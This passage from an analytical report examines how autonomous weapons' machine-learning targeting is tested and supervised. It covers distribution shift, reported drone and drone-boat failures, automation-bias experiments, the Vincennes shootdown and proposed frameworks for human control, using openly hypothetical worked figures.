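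The formula also assumes that the weapon stays the same. Metz told senators that companies may retrain the models in their drones every week, and strictly speaking each new version has completed no trials. Repeating 299 trials every week would take about 43 flights a day. Engineers can often argue that some of the old results still apply, but they can't use the formula to work out how many.

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) excludes systems that keep learning while in use, because evaluators would have to reassess such a system after every change, or its developers would have to provide guarantees about how it learns.

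The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the trials resemble the weapon's actual use. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written for Pentagon evaluators, distinguishes the number of test examples from their variety. Too few examples make the measured error rate fluctuate from one test to the next, while too little variety biases it, and evaluators may not know in which direction. Adding examples of the same kind reduces the fluctuation but not the bias, so the result looks more trustworthy than it is.

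Brown and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had seen defence programmes neglect ordinary precautions, such as keeping evaluators' test data away from developers. If developers can see the data, a model that has memorized the test may score higher than one that works on a wider range of real objects.

### How the mix of conditions changes the answer

An overall success rate depends on how often testers tried each condition. Suppose a munition succeeds in 98% of attacks in open desert and 70% in a jammed town. If testers carry out 90% of their attacks in the desert and the rest in the town, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.952. If only 30% of the attacks in battle take place in the desert, the rate is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.784. The failure rate rises from about 5% to 22%, although the munition performs as well in each setting as it did in testing.

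The mix can also lead buyers to choose the wrong weapon. Here munition B is slightly worse in the desert but much better in the town.

| | Open desert | Jammed town | Test mix (90/10) | Battle mix (30/70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Munition A** | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.952 | 0.784 |
| **Munition B** | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.925 | 0.895 |

Munition A wins the trial, but B would do much better in the battle.

If testers report results for each condition separately, as Brown and colleagues recommend, planners can correct for this by weighting each success rate by the share of attacks they expect under that condition. But a trial with few flights in the town gives an imprecise measure of performance there. If testers made 100 flights in the 90/10 mix, only ten were in the town, and seven successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. Even if planners knew the desert rate exactly,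 their estimate of the success rate in battle could range from about 54% to 95%.

For a pre-planned attack, planners know whether the radar site is in a desert or a town, so they can use the test rate for that condition and have little need for an average across conditions. They may also be able to rehearse the attack on a similar site. For dynamic targets, they have to predict where the enemy will put its radars, and the enemy is free to choose the ground. A cautious planner might therefore use the rate for the worst condition in the search area instead of an average.

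Reweighting can't help with a condition that nobody tested. If the battle moves into a snowy forest, planners have no success rate to weight.

### Distribution shift

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a model was trained or tested and the data it processes in use. A change in the mix of deserts and towns is a simple example, and other shifts are harder to correct.

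In covariate shift, objects look different but the right answers stay the same, as when snow changes a radar truck's outline in the camera image. In label shift, the proportions of the objects change, as in the valley where most of the radars had left and the civilian lorries remained. In concept shift, the right answer changes for an object that looks the same, as when friendly troops capture the radar. The munition may also encounter an object that fits no category in its training data, such as a new kind of crane with a folding arm.

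A munition could in principle detect some of these changes with its own sensors. Snow makes the images differ from those used in training, and an unfamiliar crane might too. But the sensors can't detect that a radar has changed hands, so someone has to provide that information.

Shifts are dangerous partly because models can learn the wrong features. Corso and colleagues describe a check in which researchers cover the polar bear in a photograph and see whether a model still identifies the animal's habitat as the Arctic from the snow. Testers could likewise cover the truck in the munition's pictures. If the software still reports a radar, it has probably learned to recognize something in the background, such as the bare ground of the test range.

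Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tested how a simple change in image brightness affected neural networks they had trained to steer a car in a driving simulator. They darkened or brightened recorded images of the road by up to 120 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and collected more than ten million steering predictions. When they brightened the images by 80, the predicted steering barely followed the correct course, and at 120 it clearly didn't. They placed the limit of safe use between 40 and 80.

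Sikar and Garcez propose comparing new images with the training images and stopping the system, or handing control to a person, when the difference exceeds a limit. A munition could use a similar rule to abort, but this would probably be harder than the experiment suggests. The experiment used recorded images, so a bad steering prediction never took the car somewhere even less familiar. Brightness is also easy to measure from pixel values, whereas a decoy can have the same colours as a real radar. The rule would also have to allow for ordinary variation, since the colours in unaltered images of the same road overlapped by only 80% and 83% in two of their examples.

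### Five measures of reliability

Corso and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure five properties of a model instead of relying on accuracy alone.

| Measure | What evaluators check | An example for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution accuracy** | Accuracy on new data like the training data | New pictures of trucks on the same range |
| **Distribution-shift robustness** | Accuracy on data from a different distribution | Trucks in another country or under snow |
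| **Adversarial robustness** | Accuracy when somebody alters the input to cause mistakes | A truck painted to fool the model |
| **Calibration** | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | Whether 90% of the objects with a score of 0.9 are radars |
| **Out-of-distribution detection** | Whether the model flags inputs outside its domain | Whether it reports that a crane is unfamiliar |

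Researchers compared more than 500 models on three real-world tasks, using five measures. The measures were largely independent of one another, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that is accurate on familiar pictures is also robust to a shift in the data or good at recognizing unfamiliar objects. Some methods improved several measures together, such as adding training data, combining several models, and starting from a large model already trained on other data.

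Corso and colleagues convert each of five measures to a score between 0 and 1 and average the scores. The average is convenient for comparing research methods but could mislead somebody buying a weapon. A model that scores 0.80 on all five has the same average as one that scores 0.98 on four and 0.08 on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The second model could be acceptable for attacking a bridge that planners had photographed, if they had confirmed that the scene hadn't changed. It would be a poor choice for searching a valley, because it would treat nearly everything there as familiar.

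Test data can also be mislabelled. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, are wrong, according to research that Corso and colleagues cite. If a set of military images had a similar share of wrong labels, even a perfect model would score only about 94%, so evaluators couldn't use that set to confirm an accuracy of 99%.

Neither of these studies tested a weapon. They are good evidence that accuracy on familiar data can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, but a commander can't use them to estimate how much worse a particular munition will perform in a particular place.

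### Replicator and the drone boats

American trials of autonomous systems since 2024 offer some evidence from equipment that forces bought. Many involved the Replicator programme, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023. The programme was supposed to deliver thousands of drones within two years but delivered hundreds.

*Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Sherman, is an insider account of the Replicator programme and draws lessons from it about setting goals and learning from feedback. Hicks, who announced the programme when she was deputy defense secretary, told The Wall Street Journal that it was on track when she left office in January 2025. People familiar with the programme told the newspaper that three of its dozen or so systems were unfinished or existed only as a concept when the Pentagon selected them.

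At a demonstration in California in August 2025, an uncrewed boat from BlackSea Technologies drifted away after its rudder failed, and software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025) lists both among the Replicator programme's reliability problems. The recognition errors are the only failures in the public accounts of Replicator that bear directly on whether a weapon would choose the right target. Nobody has published how many objects the boats examined or how the software classified them, so an error rate can't be calculated.

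A failure in May 2025 suggests that what the developer intends and what the user intends can differ even without an attack. The US Navy was launching 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal article, reports that boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen did so. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

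Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ we fail a lot hit piece* (2025) reports that Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, dismissed The Wall Street Journal's article as catering to analysts and executives who don't understand hardware development. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that the boats had entered a fail-safe mode. If so, they may have stopped as their developers intended, since stopping is often the safest response to an input that makes no sense. But the sailors wanted the boats to move, and once stationary, the boats became a hazard to other vessels.

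The following month, support vessels were towing drone boats out to sea with the boats' autonomy switched off. According to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that released its safety lock. In autonomous mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was still tied to the vessel towing it. It sped away, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone boat. He went into the water, and the drone boat turned towards him. Another crew rescued him, and he was not seriously injured.

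L3Harris, which supplied the boat's autonomy software, said that the operator wasn't its employee and that its software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed vehicles. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode more clearly. Those changes suggest that both the operator and the design contributed to the accident. The boat seems to have followed a sensible rule in a situation that the people who wrote the rule hadn't considered. Sceptics expect the same problem with unplanned targets.

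Reuters reported in August 2025 that during another Navy test off California in July, a software glitch stalled one boat and a second boat hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A source cited by Marine Link blamed both this collision and the capsizing on software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million after the collision.

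During Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, Anduril's software connected aerial drones from different manufacturers. People familiar with the exercise told The Wall Street Journal that these drones also sometimes struggled to coordinate and perform tasks when out of the operator's sight. This is worrying because forces want autonomy mostly for places where no operator can watch.

Testing each product by itself is unlikely to expose faults that arise when systems exchange data. Any two connected systems may interpret a message differently, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. Five systems can form 10 pairs, and 20 can form 190. A software update to one product can also affect every system connected to it.

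### Anduril's drones in tests and in Ukraine

In November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two Altius drones had crashed during US Air Force tests in Florida that month. One nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and the other spiralled down in a separate test. Anduril called the reported incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It didn't give the results of those flights, and Reuters couldn't establish how many had failed.

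The estimated crash rate depends heavily on the number of comparable flights. If two Altius drones crashed in 200 such flights, the rate was 1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3%. If they crashed in 20, the rate was 10%, with an upper bound of about 28%. A total of 2,000 hours doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because it may include flights by earlier versions of the drone and much easier flights.

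In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes a longer reply from the company, which wrote that more than 200 engineers conduct thousands of tests a year and that "we do fail … a lot". In an earlier Altius trial, Anduril found that a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously, so it paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. The company also admitted that a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats to shore. It said that a Ghost X, its small uncrewed helicopter, crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany because of a rotor problem, which it then fixed.

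In August 2025, according to razomua.media, a mechanical failure also damaged the engine of Anduril's Fury, an uncrewed fighter, during a ground test. The same month, an Anvil, which Anduril builds to intercept other drones, crashed in a test in Oregon and started a fire. Both accidents concern whether the aircraft worked, and neither shows whether they could distinguish an enemy from a friend.

Anduril reasonably argues that developers should expect failures. When engineers push a prototype until it breaks, the failure rate may reflect how difficult the tests were. For the same reason, the company's successes in development can't establish how reliable the finished weapon is. To measure that, evaluators need to test a fixed version under conditions they chose before seeing the results.

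Reports conflict on how well Anduril's Altius drones have performed in Ukraine. Anduril sent about 100 of them in 2023. Razomua.media reports that the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using them in 2024 because Russian electronic warfare often cut their communications and they failed to hit targets. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The British defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with newer Altius drones meant for the Black Sea. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets.

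These statements may all be true, because the SBU and the navy received different versions of the drone at different times, and the navy may have used them where there was less jamming. A weapon could then succeed in one place and fail in another, as munition A does in the example. Anduril acknowledged that intense electronic warfare early in the war left many drones with hit rates of 10% to 15%.

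The company's Ghost drone had similar trouble. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how Ukraine's terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at first and that the updated Ghost X, delivered in December 2023, proved its engineers had learned from them. If so, early use in combat improved the drone's ability to fly, but Anduril's reply contains no evidence about choosing targets.

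Nobody can calculate failure rates from the public record, because companies, armed forces and journalists each reveal only part of what happens. Armed forces often keep successful attacks secret. Companies advertise some of their successes, while failures tend to reach the press when an insider leaks a report or a video. Anduril suggested that the stories about its failures shared a source, and its chief executive accused established defence contractors of dirty tactics in Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty*. Anduril has confirmed several of the incidents, and the accusation doesn't disprove the others. But selective leaks could explain why the public hears more about one company than another. If Anduril had 20 failures and half of them leaked, while a less famous rival had 100 and 1 in 20 leaked, newspapers would report 10 failures for Anduril and 5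 for the rival.

### The Mojave exercise of July 2026

The US Army's Project Convergence-Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert from 20 to 29 July 2026, gave reporters an unusually good view of soldiers using new equipment. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that troops from the United States and four allied countries tried more than 90 technologies. They fought an opposing unit that could choose its own tactics, in temperatures of up to about 43 °C.

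Heat caused many of the mechanical problems. A sergeant flying Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, said it would overheat if it stayed in the air too long (DefenseScoop, *More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). According to ifeng, Anduril confirmed the overheating but said it had already tested the drone in hot and cold conditions. Both statements can be true if the earlier tests didn't include leaving drones on hot ground and then hovering them in strong sunlight, as happened here. Anduril told DefenseScoop it was speeding up changes to the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures.

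During an exercise, soldiers had to wait for drained batteries to charge before they could launch a drone from Theiss UAV Solutions, and then needed another ten minutes to get it into the air. The company's founder, Shawn Theiss, said the drone normally takes off within three minutes. He said untrained soldiers or another company's communications equipment could cause delays, and that the drones used in the exercise were more than three years old, so their batteries might have weakened. If age was the cause, tests of a new drone would not have predicted how the older one performed, even with identical software and weather.

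At Fort Irwin, desert ridges blocked signals, and soldiers sometimes had to move an antenna uphill to reconnect to the Archer, the quadcopter that had resisted old jammers in Alaska. One scout reported no Archer crashes there since the team had begun using the antenna. Simulated enemy jamming also disrupted the drones' video until the soldiers flew them higher. In the simulated battle, a platoon that had lost most of its vehicles used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing itself.

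The command network was unreliable too. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of it, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their new tablets. Poor coordination between people also limited the trials. A swarm of five small drones had to turn back when three helicopters carrying senior Army officials entered the same airspace, so the officials missed the demonstration.

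Operator mistakes were especially hard to separate from equipment faults because the Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. One soldier said that the Rogue 1, a Teledyne FLIR drone, took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second delay. A company spokesman called the delay "suspect" and said that the operators had received very little training. Both accounts of the same flight could be accurate. Training would correct a setup mistake but not a radio fault.

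The Army said it wanted selected units to try the drones in local fights and learn from them, not to fill the sky with autonomous weapons. Alex Miller, technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, added that the exercise helped the Army check manufacturers' claims. The Army's test command focused on the command network and had not released its results when DefenseScoop published its report in August.

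The exercise tested very little autonomous targeting. ifeng reports that soldiers in the demonstrations flew the drones for no more than half the maximum flight time, without full autonomy or AI assistance. According to DefenseScoop, some drones could track targets automatically, but soldiers identified the targets and decided which to attack. The overheating and lost signals are therefore evidence about whether the drones could stay in the air and in contact.

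One soldier's account shows what a test of autonomous choice would need to include. The sergeant with the Bolt-M had a single warhead and had to decide whether to use it on enemy soldiers or save it for an armoured vehicle that might appear later. Recognizing both kinds of target correctly wouldn't be enough to make that choice. Testers would also need to know what the commander expected during the rest of the mission and which other weapons the unit still had.

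## Whether a human supervisor can correct the weapon in time

Tests always leave some situations out, so armed forces often rely on an operator to catch mistakes that testers missed. If the operator can see that a munition is about to attack the wrong object and can stop it in time, it matters much less that the munition behaves differently in battle than its designers intended. Under this kind of supervision, the attack goes ahead unless the operator intervenes.

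A correction succeeds only if the operator receives information that reveals the problem, understands it and has enough time to act on it, and if the command to stop reaches the munition early enough to take effect.

These conditions are easier to meet at the known radar site. The operator knows when the munition will arrive, has a reference picture and can agree with the planners beforehand on what would justify stopping the attack. Understanding is the condition most likely to fail, because a mistaken target file that misdirects the munition would also mislead the operator. At the village the operator has no warning and no reference picture, and may be watching another munition.

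### A time budget for the two radars

Suppose the munition flies at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second. At the known site, its camera can show the operator the target from three kilometres away, 108 seconds before impact. At the village, the software selects the radar from 600 metres away, 22 seconds before impact. These figures and the times in the table are invented.

| | Known site | Village |
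|---|---|---|
| **The picture reaches the operator** | 2 s | 2 s |
| **The operator notices it** | 3 s | 8 s |
| **The operator understands the scene** | 10 s | 15 s |
| **The operator decides** | 5 s | 10 s |
| **The command arrives and the munition turns away** | 3 s | 3 s |
| **Time needed** | 23 s | 38 s |
| **Time available** | 108 s | 22 s |
| **Margin** | 85 s to spare | 16 s too late |

A faster radio link would hardly help at the village, because the operator spends 33 of the 38 seconds noticing, understanding and deciding. Designers could instead make the munition circle for 20 seconds before diving, which would leave the operator four seconds to spare, but the radar's crew could use the same 20 seconds to switch off and drive away.

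Proposed rules differ on how much time a person needs. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, from an American advocacy group, proposes at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. The operator at the village has more than four times as long and is still too late. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of proposals, which range from "sufficient time for deliberation" to the ability to intervene "at any point in time". If the link works, the munition meets the second standard throughout its flight, even though the operator can't use the link quickly enough to save the house.

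A supervisor has less time to correct each weapon when overseeing several at once. Defense and Munitions reports a live-fire test in Florida in which a single operator commanded three strike drones against three targets. If three munitions found unplanned targets at the same moment, and the operator needed 25 seconds to understand and decide on each, the operator would not get to the third for 50 seconds. In scheduled strikes, planners can avoid this delay by staggering the arrival times.

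### Experiments on relying on automation

Even an operator with enough time to intervene may accept the machine's choice too readily. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the system didn't prompt them (errors of omission).

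*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

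People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

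In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

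Those percentages look lower than the risk that matters to a commander, because they appear to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. The analysis covers 516 rounds, and the cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust of algorithms, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

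The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, which suggests that the cadets paid attention to evidence of reliability. Military education may explain their better results, but the study can't establish that because the cadets were volunteers and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier.

Neither experiment closely resembles supervising a munition. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and had to act to follow it. The operator at the village sees the munition's choice first, and a wrong attack proceeds unless the operator intervenes. Failing to intervene would be an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues couldn't test. Their 8.3% could therefore be well below the rate at which an officer would let a wrong attack continue.

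*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations that came closer to the emotional weight of the task. Random AI feedback made participants about 20% less accurate, but they were less willing to reverse their judgment when they had identified a civilian than when they had identified an enemy. This is mildly encouraging in a case like the family beside the truck, provided that the operator notices them before accepting the munition's choice.

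### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

People can also misread a system that reports correctly. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew misinterpreted data from the ship's Aegis defence system on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing, and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to launch two missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

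Kahn and colleagues instead write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The newspaper's summary of the investigation supports only the narrower claim that the crew misread accurate flight data. A crew that rejects a correct identification trusts the system too little, but one that misreads the altitude may believe it is following the system's data. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado instead accepted a wrong classification. Training operators to trust their equipment less would not have prevented all of these errors.

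The crew of the Vincennes received the information but didn't understand it, and Captain Rogers fired because he remained in doubt about a possible threat to his ship. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed to rule out an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A supervised munition also attacks when its operator remains in doubt, even if the radar threatens nobody at that moment. Designers could reverse this default by requiring the operator's approval, but the weapon would then lose the target whenever the operator is slow or the link fails.

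### Deveraux's framework for judgment before launch

Heller proposes that people could do more of the judging before an attack if they can't reliably judge it in its last seconds. In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Deveraux doubts that people supervise even defensive weapons as meaningfully as their users believe, because the engagements take seconds and operators tend to accept what the machine reports. Scharre has compared a good team of person and machine to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal's body. Deveraux cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who think the machine often directs the person instead, as in a minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body.

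Deveraux's framework rests on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. The services would train and certify the people who plan for and operate these weapons. Policy would set the level of commander who may release each weapon, with higher approval for the most controversial ones. For each mission, planners would set flight paths, engagement areas, target types and a limit on how long the weapon may operate without human contact. After an unintended engagement, investigators would share what they learned, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents. Deveraux argues that a certified staff that plans a lawful attack this way has already exercised the "appropriate" human judgment that Pentagon policy requires.

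The simplest offensive mission in the monograph is hunting air-defence radars. The weapons would search suspected enemy areas for radar signals and, if they found nothing, destroy themselves or return.

In the case of the radar at the village, the framework, like any limit set in advance, depends on planners having excluded built-up areas. If they didn't, the munition attacks the radar beside the house with everyone's prior approval, and neither certification nor authority would stop it. Accountability would help with later attacks, but Deveraux accepts that many strikes of this kind would go unobserved.

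The framework also allows commanders to give up supervision when they most need help. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, an operator uses a tablet to monitor a swarm of drones that protects the unit, but the commander may end that duty if the unit comes under attack, so that the operator can fight. This is sensible for the unit's survival, but it means the swarm may operate in battle without the supervision it had throughout the trials.

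### Devitt's advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" for a weapon that will act when they can't intervene. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directives that patients use to record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

A commander would first work through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up long, uneventful patrols so that people could follow every decision. The signed directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it can handle, its authorized missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures and the records the weapon must keep. In use, the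 weapon would compare its sensor data with the written scenarios and carry out the response the commander had authorized.

A commander could direct the munition to attack a radar in open ground, ask for instructions if there are buildings nearby, and abort if nobody answers. These orders capture more of the commander's intent than a search area and a list of targets. The munition would then respond correctly to a radar near a house in a village, as long as its sensors or map showed the house.

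Writing enough scenarios is difficult. Ten yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether there are people nearby or whether the aircraft have already passed, produce 1,024 combinations. Commanders can group many combinations under one rule, but they can't write a rule for a fact they didn't think of. Devitt concedes that medical directives often fail to produce the intended outcomes because patients' conditions change quickly and planners can't discuss every possibility in enough depth. But Devitt argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that commanders can limit it to functions they can plan for.

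A directive could require the munition to abort whenever no scenario fits. That rule fails when the software fails to detect the family beside the truck and matches the scene to "radar in open ground". The munition then follows the directive for that scenario, and the commander's reasoning has no effect.

### Whether supervision should count as a safeguard

The Pentagon already exempts certain operator-supervised defensive weapons from senior review. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine's frontline* defends relying on supervision, using the example of the Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that during a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. A supervisor who is too late to prevent one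 bad interception may still be able to switch the system off before the next. The radar-hunting munition can attack only once, so its operator can't correct it that way, although headquarters could ground the remaining munitions if somebody noticed the mistake.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) takes the opposite view, that automation bias, short decision times and the speed of machines reduce supervision to rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee meaningful supervision, because approval can become routine. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to the UN talks, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little if any judgment.

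The dispute is partly about numbers that nobody has published. The figures below are hypothetical probabilities that each of the four conditions holds, given that the earlier ones do.

| | Known site | Village |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator receives the information** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **The operator understands it** | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| **There is time to act** | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| **The command reaches the munition** | 0.99 | 0.90 |
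| **Share of wrong attacks stopped** | 83% | 22% |

If 10 in every 100 attacks would be wrong without supervision, supervision reduces that to about 2 at sites like the known one and 8 at places like the village. Both are improvements, so ARI's argument doesn't show that supervision is worthless. But jamming could reduce the chance of a correction to almost zero, because the picture and the command to stop usually depend on the same link.

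Overestimating supervision could also make a weapon more dangerous. Officials might accept software that makes 20 wrong attacks in 100 instead of 10 because they expect an operator to stop the extra ones. At places like the village, the operator would stop about 4 and let 16 through, more than the 10 the better software would have made without supervision. It is therefore reasonable to count a supervisor as a safeguard only for uses in which real operators have stopped wrong attacks during trials, with as many weapons to watch and as poor a link as they would have in battle. A supervisor might qualify at the known site but not at the village, even with the same munition and screen.

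## How to assess the gap before deployment

An operator who could stop most wrong attacks at the known site might stop very few at the village, so a single overall score for the munition would hide the difference that matters most. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests but, as NOTUS points out, contains no specific testing protocols for AI. Testers therefore have to assemble a procedure from other sources. A reasonable one has nine steps:

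1. State what the developer and the user intend in a form that testers can check.
2. Define the operating envelope.
3. List the hazards.
4. Simulate the missions.
5. Test real hardware.
6. Run trials with real users and an opposing team.
7. Write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the weapon is fit for a stated use in stated conditions.
8. Set limits on use.
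9. Monitor the weapon and retest it.

A bad result at any step may send the team back to an earlier one.

### Making the two intentions testable

Developer intent is easier to test, because engineers can compare a flight log with the specification.

Commanders leave much of what they intend unsaid. To learn more of it, testers could show five officers 200 recorded scenes containing a radar and have each officer choose, alone, between attacking, asking for instructions and aborting. If all five agree on 160 scenes, the munition should make the same choice in those. Competent officers disagree about the other 40, so testers have no right answer to compare the munition with. The safest requirement for those scenes is that the munition asks an operator for instructions, or aborts if it has no link. If most of the 40 scenes are in villages, the officers have found a limit on the munition's use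 before its first flight.

These officers shouldn't come from the team that designed the munition. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) argues that many apparent failures come from systems that work properly but whose measure of success differs from their users'. Such mismatches often appear only when untrained people use the system.

Testers can also state intent separately for each of the munition's autonomous capabilities. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes that developers keep a record with 11 entries for each capability, including its intended uses, known risks, outside connections and the training its users need. In the paper's facial recognition example, the entry on testing covers whether the system can detect that a person is wounded or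 surrendering. The munition's camera can't detect that a radar's crew has surrendered, so testers would record that limitation in the same entry and add it to the list of hazards.

### The operating envelope and the hazards

The operating envelope needs limits that testers and planners can check. If the limit is "no more than two buildings within 300 metres", the test team knows what to build on the range and planners know what to look up on a map. "Away from villages" is too vague for either purpose. A limit on jamming is harder to apply, because planners may not learn that the enemy is jamming until the munition has lost its link.

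Engineers can organize the hazards in a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the munition to attack a civilian lorry, its software has to mistake the lorry for a radar truck, a check for unfamiliar objects has to miss the mistake, and the operator has to fail to stop the attack. If these failures happen in 2%, 30% and 78% of cases, the munition attacks 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.78 = 0.0047 of the civilian lorries it examines, or about 5 in 1,000. If the service will tolerate only 1 in 1,000, and neither the check nor the operator can improve, engineers have to cut the software's error rate from 2% to about 0.4%.

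The recognition software and the check may not fail independently. If a lorry closely resembles a radar truck, the software can misidentify it and the check can fail to flag it as unfamiliar, both because of that resemblance. If the check misses 60% of such lorries instead of 30%, the rate of wrong attacks doubles.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues use fault trees to turn a safety target for a whole system into targets for its parts. The team, which includes two researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, measures a model's reliability against its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input will occur in use. They suggest, as a possible standard, that the system be at least as safe overall as the people or conventional equipment it replaces. They tried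 the approach on underwater and ground vehicles. It is harder to apply to a weapon because the enemy can deliberately change the operational profile.

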